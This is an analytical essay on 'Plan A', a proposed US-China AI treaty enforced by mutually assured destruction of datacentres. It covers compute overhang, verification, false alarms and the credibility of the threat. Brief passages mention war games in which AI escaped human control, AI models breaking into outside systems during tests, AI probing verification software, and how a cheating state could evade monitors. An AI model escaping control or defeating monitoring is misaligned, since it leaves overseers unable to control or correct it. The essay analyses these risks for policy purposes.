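Each country would keep a reserve of chips that the other could not destroy, equal in compute to what it had before the deal. The plan's term for this reserve is cold-storage compute. A government that signed would therefore risk only the compute it gained while the deal was in force, which should make signing easier.

Chips from 2030 would still suit cold storage quite well in 2040, despite being badly out of date, because the storage is meant to put each country back where it was, not keep it at the frontier.

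### What would lead to destruction

Kokotajlo describes several ways the deal could fail. One country might start an intelligence explosion and ignore everyone's protests, or stop letting the other see what its datacentres were doing. The two might also go to war over something unrelated, such as Taiwan. Either side could then destroy the other's new compute, but it would have to expect the same in return.

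Kokotajlo wants any government that destroys the other side's datacentres to suffer a heavy loss itself. If the loss were small, a government might threaten the other's datacentres over a tariff. He expects ordinary diplomacy to settle lesser disputes about AI. Suppose a Chinese company tests a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, which could make them much more capable and break the methods that keep them safe, and the Chinese regulator allows it despite American objections. The United States could impose tariffs or new export controls, but it would destroy the datacentres only if it feared the new method more than the loss of its own compute.

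*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how the two countries could destroy each other's compute but includes almost nothing about how they would make decisions. This is a serious gap because the two governments are much more likely to disagree about whether a new training method is allowed than to see an open breach. If nobody has the authority to settle that question, each can accuse the other of breaking the deal.

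### How much an overhang would speed up a race

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold rise (two tenfold rises) would therefore make it about 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold rise (four tenfold rises) about 600 times faster.

In Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and roughly another hundredfold by 2040. Suppose an intelligence explosion in 2030 would have taken a year.

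| Deal collapses in | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

Hardly any government could hold a meeting within 14 hours, let alone understand what was happening. In Kokotajlo's own, milder example, a year shrinks to about a month by 2033, which he also considers extremely scary.

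The figure for 2040 is much less certain than the one for 2033. The plan gives a range for how fast compute would grow after 2034, and Forethought used the middle of it. Across that range, the speed-up by 2040 runs from about 240 to about 1,600. The estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes the explosion five times faster matters even more. If each tenfold rise only doubled the speed, the explosion would take three months in 2033 and 23 days in 2040.

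Some steps also take time however many chips a project has. If an experiment takes a week, a researcher with a thousand times as much compute may still have to wait a week. Suppose that compute can't shorten a tenth of the original year, about 37 days. The other 328 days shrink to 13 in 2033 and to half a day in 2040, so the explosion takes 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. On these assumptions, the second hundredfold rise in compute saves less than two weeks.

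A project could avoid some of the waiting by running more experiments at once or by simulating them. But to cut a year to a day, it would have to avoid nearly all of the waiting on its first attempt, so the 14-hour figure is best read as an extreme case. Even a drop from a year to five or seven weeks would justify worrying about the overhang.

How worrying this is also depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have killed everyone, as some people believe, then a faster one in 2040 can't be much worse, and the extra years are worth having. But if the world would have had too few chips to sustain an explosion in 2030, the deal could create a danger that did not exist before, as Forethought notes.

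### Going back to the position before the deal

Destroying the new chips would remove this speed-up. If only the cold-storage chips survived, a project would have to start with roughly the compute of 2030, and the explosion would take about a year again. Destroying the new chips would also restore something close to the old balance between countries. Forethought took these shares from the plan's figures.

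| | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040, under the deal | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| After destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% |

If the world had 100 units of compute before the deal, it would have a million in 2040, of which the United States would have 350,000, China 200,000 and everyone else 450,000. After the vulnerable datacentres were destroyed, the United States would have 80 units, China 8 and everyone else 12. Both superpowers would lose more than 99.9% of their compute, but China would fall from more than half the American total to a tenth of it, which a Chinese leader would have to consider before ordering an attack.

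On these figures, a purely bilateral arrangement would not work for long. If the United States and China destroyed only each other's new compute in 2040, they would have 88 units between them while other countries still had 450,000. So other countries' chips would have to be exposed too. In Forethought's example, if the United States could reach only some European datacentres and China only the others, the United States would have to trust China to destroy its share, even though China might be working with Europe.

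MACD would reverse the growth in chips but not the growth in knowledge. Companies would have published ten years of research on algorithms, including techniques that regulators had judged too dangerous to use. Anybody who stopped obeying the regulators could use those techniques at once. China would have caught up in algorithms and probably in chip design. Forethought therefore thinks that China would be stronger after a failed deal than it is today, even with its old share of the compute.

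### The treaty drafted by MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025 that aims to stop the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely. The United States and China would lead it, as in Plan A, but it would restrict AI much more tightly. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $540,000 at release, would have to keep the chips in a registered and monitored site.

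MIRI's draft treaty would gather chips in a few places so that they are easier to inspect and, if the treaty fails, easier to destroy. But the draft doesn't say how far the sites must be from cities, and it doesn't move them to a third country. It would allow a government to gather its chips at its biggest existing datacentres. For the United States, these would include Colossus 2 in Memphis, where an attack could kill many people.

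A rule on distance would easily fix the omission, and would cost far less than moving an industry to Mongolia. MIRI's version also requires less of everyone, because no other country would have to agree to host the datacentres and neither country would have to build its most valuable assets beside its main rival.

Both proposals overlap with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks complained to the AI Futures Project that Plan A relied on a special case of MAIM without citing it. The group called this an oversight and promised to add a footnote. Plan A adds an agreement in advance that each side will stay vulnerable and arrange its datacentres accordingly.

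### How likely the authors think it is

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Friedman reports that the individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%. The ranges may differ because estimates changed over time, since Kokotajlo had revised his by the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare.

Friedman also cites the project's estimate of a 48% chance that the deal, once adopted, would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 5–20% chance of adoption, this implies about a 3–10% chance that governments will adopt the deal and keep it in good order for a decade. Even then, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

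The history of arms control gives some support to this pessimism. Astral Codex Ten points to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted little more than two years, and to the strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which held for decades before expiring in 2026. If a deal has about an even chance of breaking down within ten years, it needs to include a plan for what would then happen to the chips.

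The hardest problem may be that terms attractive to one government would put off the other. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, concessions that Friedman thinks Washington would refuse. If the deal instead preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as a way of holding China down. Kokotajlo suspects that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. He thinks China's leaders are not very worried about losing control of AI and believe time is on their side, but that they may change their minds once they see they can't catch up.

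One reader of the plan raised a different doubt about China. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer might still weaken Xi Jinping and the people around him, who would have to sign it. Someone answered that losing the race to the United States would threaten those leaders even more. That is a good reply if they expect superintelligence soon, but it has little force if they expect a long and gradual competition, as most Chinese experts did in the RAND essay discussed earlier.

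Kokotajlo's main reason for hope is that governments can change their minds quickly under pressure. His group has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. The American and Chinese players quite often agreed to shut AI down, though usually after an AI had already escaped human control. In about ten games, the organisers told players at the start that both countries wanted something like Plan A. These games went better on average, though a few ended badly. The games are weak evidence about real leaders, who must satisfy voters, generals and companies, but they suggest that a deal is more plausible after an accident than before one.

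### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed on very little that resembles Plan A. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios.

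Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained that commitment.

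Neither government has announced anything that would require it to declare its chips, admit foreign inspectors or limit AI training. The two countries are moving further apart on chips. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen talks, and China promised to retaliate.

The incident channel is the most practical of these steps. It resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They took nine more years to sign the treaty that left their cities exposed to each other's missiles, whereas under Plan A, inspections and monitoring would be ready by 2030.

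## Detecting a breach in time and telling it from a false alarm

A government that destroyed its rival's new compute would have to expect to lose its own, so it would want to be very sure before acting. It would need evidence that someone was doing what the agreement forbids on enough chips to be dangerous, and that the rival government either supported the work or would not stop it in time.

It would also need to know where the work was happening. Destroying China's Canadian datacentres would end a forbidden project run in them, but if the project was at a secret site in China, destroying them would punish the breach without stopping it.

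In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking what declared chips are doing from checking that nobody has a large undeclared stock. They interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually do both, using six largely independent methods. Some rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has never been tested against a determined cheat.

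### Finding the chips

A chip register lists every AI chip with its owner and location. Inspectors can compare it with factory records and investigate any chip that left a factory but isn't listed at any datacentre. This should work well for new chips, because so few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think two governments could already follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Chips that already exist when the deal begins are harder to account for.

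Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but have matched only 15% to particular buildings. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5%. Plan A estimates that two cooperating governments could find 98.5% by using sales records and their power to demand answers. That forecast is plausible, but nobody has yet tried to find the chips this way.

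The records can miss many smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence, mostly in indictments and press investigations, that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, about a third of all of China's compute. If that is right, more than half of the smuggled compute left no public trace. Timing a chip's replies can show roughly where it is, but this method can't locate a chip that doesn't reply.

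Inspectors can also search for datacentres by satellite. This reliably finds those that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is distinctive, while a smaller site's looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single small test, in which software that classified satellite pictures found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government was actively concealing them, though they thought the largest would be difficult to hide.

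Searching electricity records for AI datacentres would also turn up many other sites, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use a lot of power day and night too. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency sites, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on chips and their supply chain rather than relying on spotting secret datacentres, partly because developers are learning to spread a training run across several sites. A treaty that exempted small datacentres might therefore miss a large project.

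### Seeing what the chips are doing

Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think that if governments let inspectors in, they could start at once by counting chips and installing cameras to show that nobody removes any. Arms control provides a good precedent, as American inspectors lived for years beside a Soviet missile factory, with equipment to X-ray what left it, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, concluded that with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those arms control has managed.

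Unlike a missile, a chip can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model within a day. Governments would therefore need to monitor how chips are used as well as where they are, and they could not rely on the developer's own reports. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that several governments already require such reports, but that these reports do not replace outside checks.

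One way to detect a breach is to account for every hour of every chip's time. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its owner can show what the chips were doing for 99% of that time, 720,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all month, and inspectors can judge whether it is enough to matter.

Inspectors would still have to check that the owner's account was true. They could rerun randomly chosen pieces of work and see whether the results matched. If 1% of the entries in the account were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, even if the datacentre was huge. But the inspectors would need to rerun the work on computers that both sides trust, and each side would worry that the other was using those computers to steal its models. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard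 to do.

Power meters inside the building would intrude less. They can show that the chips are busy, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could tell permitted work from forbidden work if a government were trying to deceive the inspectors.

They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering questions in text need to exchange very little. A datacentre could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. It could then serve customers almost normally but would be extremely inefficient at large training runs. Inspectors would only need to check the links, not read any code, and a cheat would have to change equipment that inspectors could see. The method would not work for sites allowed to train.

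The most detailed view would come from the chips themselves, if they kept reliable logs of their work. But the United States and China would each have to trust logs from the other's chips, and older chips might need replacing. Devices attached to existing chips would partly avoid both problems. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such device in under two years, but found that most methods needed years of research. Astral Codex Ten says Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years. In both estimates, the time starts only when someone funds the work. IFP, an American think tank, wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable datacentre, which would be a good way to learn whether the methods work together.

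The monitoring software could itself be attacked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its AI models broke into real outside systems during tests. Forethought worries that a cheating government could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the verification system, and suggests guardrails against such work in AI systems everywhere. A government willing to break the main agreement might also remove the guardrails. It would be safer to have cameras, meters and human inspectors that do not depend on the same software.

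### Insiders and spies

Anyone working on a large secret project might reveal it. Suppose the project employs 500 people, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of informing inspectors in any year. The chance that at least one does so within five years is about 92%. If each person's annual chance is instead 1 in 10,000, the total falls to 22%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for a Chinese or American military project. The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently, but people who work together may all stay silent for the same reasons.

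Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, since they need little or no new technology. Baker and colleagues think they could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the breach and how well those people can lie. Governments would have to protect informants from their own state, perhaps by letting them leave with their families.

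Intelligence agencies already work without the other side's permission, and they may be the only ones to learn of a project that never appears in any register. But an agency that reveals how it knows something may lose the source, so its government might be convinced of a breach but unable to prove it to anyone else. After the war in Iraq, many governments would want more than an assurance.

| Method | Can it find hidden chips? | Can it show what declared chips do? | Readiness |
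|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and supply records | Yes, from gaps in the records | No | Partial records exist |
| Inspections | Only where inspectors may go | Partly | Usable at once, given access |
| Satellites and heat | Large sites | No | In use |
| Power measurement | Large sites, with many innocent suspects | Roughly | Meters exist; reliable analysis does not |
| Monitoring of chip use | No | Yes | Mostly needs development |
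| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Yes | Usable soon; effectiveness unknown |
| National intelligence | Yes | Yes | In use; hard to prove to others |

### How far a covert project could get

Plan A assumes that whatever verification misses will be too small to win a race. The covert project in its main example has 500,000 H100-equivalents, five times the largest size that Koopmanschap and Barten felt unable to rule out, so the plan allows the cheat a fairly generous amount of compute.

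The AI Futures Project expects the covert project to need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a leading company has 20 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world total that the plan expects in 2029, and could complete an intelligence explosion in a year. The covert project has a fortieth as much compute. If each tenfold difference in compute makes a fivefold difference in speed, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the covert project would need about 13 years.

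If a tenfold difference in compute only doubles the speed, a covert project needs about three years. The same assumption made the compute overhang look much less dangerous in the previous section. So anyone who thinks compute matters less than the AI Futures Project thinks it does should worry less about the overhang and more about covert projects.

Better algorithms would also help a covert project. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year, a project with a fortieth of the leader's compute reaches that capability less than three and a half years after the leader could have. Plan A would slow algorithmic progress, but it would also require companies to publish their research, which a covert project could read. The plan acknowledges that a breakthrough in continual learning would greatly help anyone working in secret.

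A covert project can become harder to sustain as its chips age. If the two governments control the supply of new chips, the project has to keep using its old ones, and chips have typically been used for frontier training for only about four years. Even so, Astral Codex Ten gives covert projects as one reason governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

### The time budget

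A breach inside a declared datacentre could move much faster, because it would have far more chips. The other side has to detect it, decide what to do and destroy the compute before the breach succeeds:

*detection time + decision time + destruction time < time the breach needs*

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo warns that under monthly audits a company could start work as soon as the auditors left and have a month before they returned. If detection takes up to 30 days, leaders take a week to decide, and destruction takes two days, the total is up to 39 days. Daily monitoring cuts it to 10. The table compares both totals with the lengths of an intelligence explosion worked out in the previous section.

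| Start of breach | Time the breach needs | Monthly audits (39 days) | Daily monitoring (10 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 year | In time | In time |
| 2033 | 15 days | Too late | In time |
| 2033, if some experiments can't be hurried | 50 days | In time | In time |
| 2040 | 14 hours | Too late | Too late |
| 2040, if some experiments can't be hurried | 37 days | Too late | In time |

Even daily monitoring leaves only five days to spare in the faster case for 2033. The real deadline may be earlier because, as Forethought points out, a cheating government could copy its improved model and research out of the datacentre halfway through, then use them to get ahead after both sides had lost their chips. Under Plan A, network connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. But the cheating government's own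 companies would run the site, so these precautions would work only if the other side could check them. They would also be less effective at stopping someone from taking out a short but valuable idea than a huge file of weights.

Kokotajlo proposes continuously publishing what happens in the datacentres, so that rival companies, academics and foreign governments can read the logs. He thinks this would reveal a dangerous project about as fast as anyone could notice it. It would also make deception harder, because a few government auditors might mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research, whereas a rival's experts would have the skill and the motive to expose it. Full publication would probably lead to fewer missed breaches but more false accusations, because rivals would also have a motive to exaggerate.

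Destruction could be almost immediate if chips needed frequent "continue" messages and the other side stopped sending them. There would still be a delay while people decided whether to act. Forethought suggests that, as the overhang grows, governments could programme highly reliable AI systems to bomb the datacentres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would save days, but people would lose the chance to notice that the alarm was false.

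### How often an alarm would be genuine

Suppose the two countries have 100 datacentres between them and monitors check each one every day for ten years. That makes 365,000 checks. If only one check in 10,000 wrongly reports a breach, there will be about 36 false alarms, or one roughly every hundred days.

Suppose one real breach occurs in those ten years, and the monitors have a 90% chance of detecting it. On average they give 0.9 genuine alarms and 36.5 false ones, so the chance that any one alarm is genuine is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 36.5), or about 2%. A government that destroyed datacentres whenever the alarm sounded would almost certainly destroy some by mistake within the first two years.

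The alarm is still very useful. Before it sounds, the chance that a given site is in breach on a given day is 1 in 365,000. Afterwards it is about 1 in 42, which is more than high enough to justify sending inspectors but far too low to justify an attack.

A second check, made only after an alarm, would greatly improve the odds of telling a real breach from a false alarm. Suppose it also catches 90% of real breaches, and both checks must indicate a breach before anyone considers destruction.

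| Checks required | False alarms in ten years | Chance of catching the breach | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 36.5 | 90% | 2% |
| With a second check that is wrong 1 time in 100 | 0.37 | 81% | 69% |
| With a second check that is wrong 1 time in 10,000 | 0.004 | 81% | 99.6% |

The second check can be useful even if it is much less accurate than the first. Even if it confirms 1% of false alarms, it raises the chance that an alarm is genuine from 2% to 69%. But the two checks together miss 19% of real breaches instead of 10%, and a 31% chance that a confirmed alarm is false would still be very high for a decision of this size.

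These figures also assume that the checks are independent, but they may not be. Two sensors might depend on the same faulty power supply, or two analysts might use the same out-of-date list of permitted work. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that always makes both checks wrong. With a second check that is otherwise wrong 1 time in 100, about four false alarms would get through in ten years, and the chance that a confirmed alarm was genuine would drop from 69% to 17%. Governments should therefore prioritise getting different kinds of evidence over perfecting one kind. A person who goes in and inspects the cables can be a better second check than another expensive sensor.

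The rates here are invented. Real ones will have to come from trials, because nobody has run such a system between rival states. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how often countries cheat. With ten breaches in ten years instead of one, about 20% of the single-check alarms would be genuine. An alarm is therefore less likely to be genuine under a deal that deters cheating well.

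Confirming an alarm also takes time, so it gets harder to be both quick and sure as the overhang grows. Three days of inspection matters little when a breach takes a year, but in the faster case for 2033 it uses up more than half of the spare time under daily monitoring. By 2040, in the fastest case, inspectors might not reach the site in time.

### The comparison with missile radar

Nuclear powers face a similar problem and have so far avoided a mistaken launch. In the discussion below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author argues that they have a big advantage because radar stations can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can detect them. Detecting an AI breach would be more like relying on a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, to agree that missiles had been launched or might have been.

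Early-warning radars and satellites can report attacks that aren't happening. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Other evidence helped in both cases. In 1960 the Soviet leader was in New York, which made an attack unlikely, and in 1983 Soviet ground radars did not detect the reported missiles.

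Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge whether a warning of a nuclear missile attack was false. Governments that suspected a forbidden training run in the early 2030s might have days or weeks, which is enough to send inspectors and demand an explanation. The extra time could make a false alarm easier to handle with AI than with nuclear weapons, until the overhang (the capacity for rapid AI progress that builds up while training is restricted) shortened it.

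A more worrying difference from missile warning is that evidence about AI is harder to interpret. Nobody disputes that hundreds of incoming missiles are dangerous, but a government could know exactly what a Chinese company was training and still disagree with Beijing about whether the model was safe. More sensors would not settle that disagreement. Plan A would set a ceiling on AI capabilities that rose over time, but the tests for whether a model is above it are still crude. Kokotajlo admits that dangers could be ambiguous. The monitors would give no alarm if regulators approved something that was in fact very dangerous, which is the mistake he says he worries about most.

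An agreement could avoid some of this ambiguity by defining a breach as a visible act, such as barring inspectors, disconnecting the monitors or joining groups of chips that are supposed to stay separate. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and an AI treaty could make refusal a violation in itself. Such rules would give both governments a clearer warning, although a storm or a broken cable can also silence a monitor. They would work best against a government that broke the deal openly, since one that wanted to cheat in secret would keep letting the inspectors in.

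## Whether a government would carry out the threat after a real breach

Suppose that in 2040 inspectors confirm that the United States is running an intelligence explosion in its Mongolian datacentres, and the US government admits it but refuses to stop. China would no longer have to worry about a false alarm, but it would still have to decide whether destroying the American compute was worth the consequences.

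### The choice after a breach

If China attacks, the United States will almost certainly destroy China's new compute in return. On Plan A's figures for 2040, the attack would cut American compute from 350,000 units to the 80 in cold storage, while China would still have 200,000. An American president would be unlikely to accept that gap. China therefore has to assume that attacking would mean losing its own datacentres.

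If China holds back, both countries keep their compute and race, and the United States has a head start.

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if China holds back, and *q* the chance if it destroys the American compute. Let *C* be the cost of a catastrophe, *E* the economic loss when China's own compute goes, and *L* the loss of competitive position, meaning how much worse China's prospects in the race become. Holding back has an expected cost of *pC*. Destroying the compute has an expected cost of *qC* + *E* + *L*. China should carry out its threat only if destruction costs less, which means:

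(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *E* + *L*

A government that thinks only about consequences will destroy datacentres after a breach only if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would cause, exceeds the economic loss plus the loss of competitive position. The broken promise isn't part of this condition because destroying datacentres can't undo the breach.

The table applies the condition to two kinds of government. "Catastrophe" here means that humans lose control of AI, and it costs 100 units.

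| | Fears loss of control | Mainly fears losing the race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if it holds back | 60% | 5% |
| Chance if it destroys the compute | 20% | 3% |
| Value of the reduction | 40 | 2 |
| Economic loss | 20 | 20 |
| Loss of competitive position | 6 | 6 |
| Does it carry out the threat? | Yes (40 > 26) | No (2 < 26) |

The numbers are invented. The 6 comes from supposing that China would lose 60 units under American domination and that destroying the compute would raise the chance of that domination from 70% to 80%.

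A government that cares only about the race might still attack if it thought this would improve its chances. Suppose it expects a 95% chance of being dominated if it holds back and a 50% chance if it attacks. Attacking then improves its competitive position by 27 units, which is more than the economic loss of 20. Its decision therefore depends heavily on whether the destruction would help or hurt it in the race.

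### Does the nuclear comparison point the wrong way?

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks this choice is the weakest part of the proposal. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops the United States from attacking Russia, as intended. Under mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), the same fear would stop China from destroying American datacentres after an American breach, so the breach would go unpunished.

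He is right about the incentives, and the compute figures strengthen his case. The cheating country's retaliation is more credible than the punishment, because a country that has just lost nearly all its compute has a strong reason to inflict the same loss on its rival.

A closer nuclear comparison is the American promise to defend Western Europe. If Soviet tanks had invaded West Germany, a president would have had to risk American cities that were still intact by using nuclear weapons first. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. The promise was never tested, because the Soviet Union didn't invade, and it may never have wanted to. But Soviet leaders had to consider that the United States might keep it.

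A doubtful threat can therefore deter, but under MACD punishment may still have to be very likely. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 units to the cheat, as in the earlier example about sabotage, and that it would lose 25 units if it lost its new compute. On average, the cheat gains unless the chance of punishment is at least 80%, the point at which a one-in-five chance of gaining 100 balances a four-in-five chance of losing 25. That is easier to achieve than the 95% in the sabotage example, where the cheat risked only the cost of its project, but it is still very high. A cautious government might decide not to cheat at a much lower chance of punishment.

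The threat is also more believable from the United States than from China. Davidson points out that destruction would leave China much further behind the United States in compute. If China cheated, an American president would therefore have a competitive reason to carry out the threat, in addition to any fear of losing control of AI. Chinese leaders considering such a deal would presumably notice that the American threat was more credible than their own.

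### Copying the weights out first

A government that cheated could reduce its losses by saving copies of its work elsewhere. Davidson describes how it might plan this. It would compromise the verification system, start the intelligence explosion in secret, and continually copy weights and research out of the datacentres. It would also prepare to defend the sites for as long as possible.

The precautions against copying might fail, because the cheating country's own people would run the site. But running the copied weights would still require chips. With 80 units of compute instead of 350,000, the United States could run only about one copy of a model for every 4,400 it ran before.

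The head start would remain, though. Suppose the United States is halfway through its intelligence explosion when China finds out, and that the whole explosion would have taken a year with the compute the United States had before the deal. The table uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an explosion five times faster.

| | Time the US still needs | Time China needs |
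|---|---|---|
| Both keep their compute | Half a day | A day and a half |
| Both lose it, but the US copied its work out | 6 months | 5 years |
| Both lose it, and the US copied nothing | 1 year | 5 years |

The top row comes from estimates for 2040 and is as extreme as they are. But China loses the race in every row, so attacking can't make its competitive position much worse, and it gains time. Six months is long enough to negotiate, rally other countries or persuade the American public, but half a day is not.

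Copying halves the time that China gains and also makes cheating more attractive. If the head start is still worth 10 units to the cheat after it loses its compute, punishment leaves it 15 units worse off instead of 25, and the chance of punishment must now exceed 87% to make cheating a losing choice.

The attack might also fail. Davidson suggests that a country that cheats could disrupt its rival's military operations, fly in troops to hold the datacentres, or secretly disable the mechanism its rival would use to shut down the chips. China would probably suffer retaliation even if its attack failed. For the government that fears loss of control, a 70% chance of success would lower the value of attacking from 40 to 28, just above the 26 it would lose by attacking. At 60%, the value would be 24, so the government should not attack.

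### A price that rises every year

To keep the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and expect to lose its own. By the late 2030s, these factories and robots would make up most of both countries' physical economies.

In Plan A, a president who gave the order would immediately cancel nearly every voter's income, years after most of their jobs had disappeared. Only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37, according to 80,000 Hours. Everyone receives a citizens' dividend, which Astral Codex Ten says the government would tie to the amount of compute. The dividend starts at $25,000 a year per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

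Companies would object even sooner. Davidson mentions Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls on its chips. Those controls only cut Nvidia off from some of its customers, and Davidson expects the pressure against destroying most of the economy to be orders of magnitude greater.

Governments sometimes accept large losses when they are frightened. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi recalls that during the Covid pandemic governments closed businesses and kept people at home because of a disease with at most a low single-digit percentage chance of death. Few people would have predicted this in January 2020. But world output fell by only about 3% that year, governments could lift the restrictions, and they didn't risk retaliation from a rival. People could also see others dying, whereas after a breach a president might have to act before AI had hurt anyone.

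The economic loss from carrying out the threat therefore grows for as long as the deal lasts. The danger grows too, because the compute overhang makes a possible intelligence explosion faster each year. Whether the threat becomes more or less believable depends on which of the two a government notices more. It may notice the economic loss more, because voters see their incomes every month.

### Leaders who change their minds

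MACD would work only if both governments stayed convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was unacceptably dangerous. Davidson doubts this would last, because presidents change and public support for restricting AI may fade. A leader who was merely unsure might take several days to decide, which could be too long.

The nuclear agreement with Iran is a discouraging example. President Obama's government negotiated it in 2015, and President Trump abandoned it in 2018 although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether someone has broken an agreement but can't give a government a reason to keep accepting it as leaders and relative power change. He would prefer to start with narrow obligations and write them into domestic laws that could survive an election.

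A rival that plans to cheat can also wait for a leader who isn't willing to carry out the threat, so the weakest leader's resolve matters more than the average leader's. Suppose a country has three leaders in a row during the deal, and each has an 80% chance of being willing. The chance that at least one is unwilling is 49%.

### The answer from Plan A's lead author

Luisa Rodriguez put Davidson's objection to Daniel Kokotajlo on 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo replied that the huge downside was deliberate, and that a government would accept it if it expected to be conquered as a result of the intelligence explosion, even if it wasn't worried about losing control of AI.

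He agreed that the threat might fail in less frightening cases. In his example, the deal has gone fairly well for several years, and AI safety research has made real progress. A new American president who is enthusiastic about AI lets companies start an intelligence explosion that they say is safe. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think disaster is unlikely and may be "too chicken" to wreck the world economy to prevent it. The United States goes ahead despite the threat, and the other governments can only hope the companies are right.

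Kokotajlo considers this much better than where the world is heading now. The world would have had several extra years to study AI and criticise the companies' safety arguments. The risk would also be fairly low, because otherwise the other governments would have acted.

That last step is too optimistic. For the governments in the table, an attack is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 26 percentage points. Even if everyone agreed that an explosion had a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe and that destroying the compute would remove that risk completely, these governments would let the explosion go ahead. A smaller economic loss would lower the threshold, but even with no economic loss, the 6 units of competitive loss would keep them from acting on a 5% risk.

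The comparison with today is more favourable to him, though it depends on how dangerous an intelligence explosion would have been without the deal. Several years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But if nobody destroys the compute, the explosion would also use all the chips that accumulated in the meantime.

### Smaller punishments

A government that wouldn't wreck its own economy to carry out the threat might still attack a single datacentre. Suppose China has 50 datacentres, the United States is cheating at one of its own, and each side expects to lose one if China attacks. If losing all 50 would set China back 26 units, losing one would set it back about half a unit. Even a government that mainly fears losing the race would attack, because stopping the intelligence explosion is worth 2 units to it.

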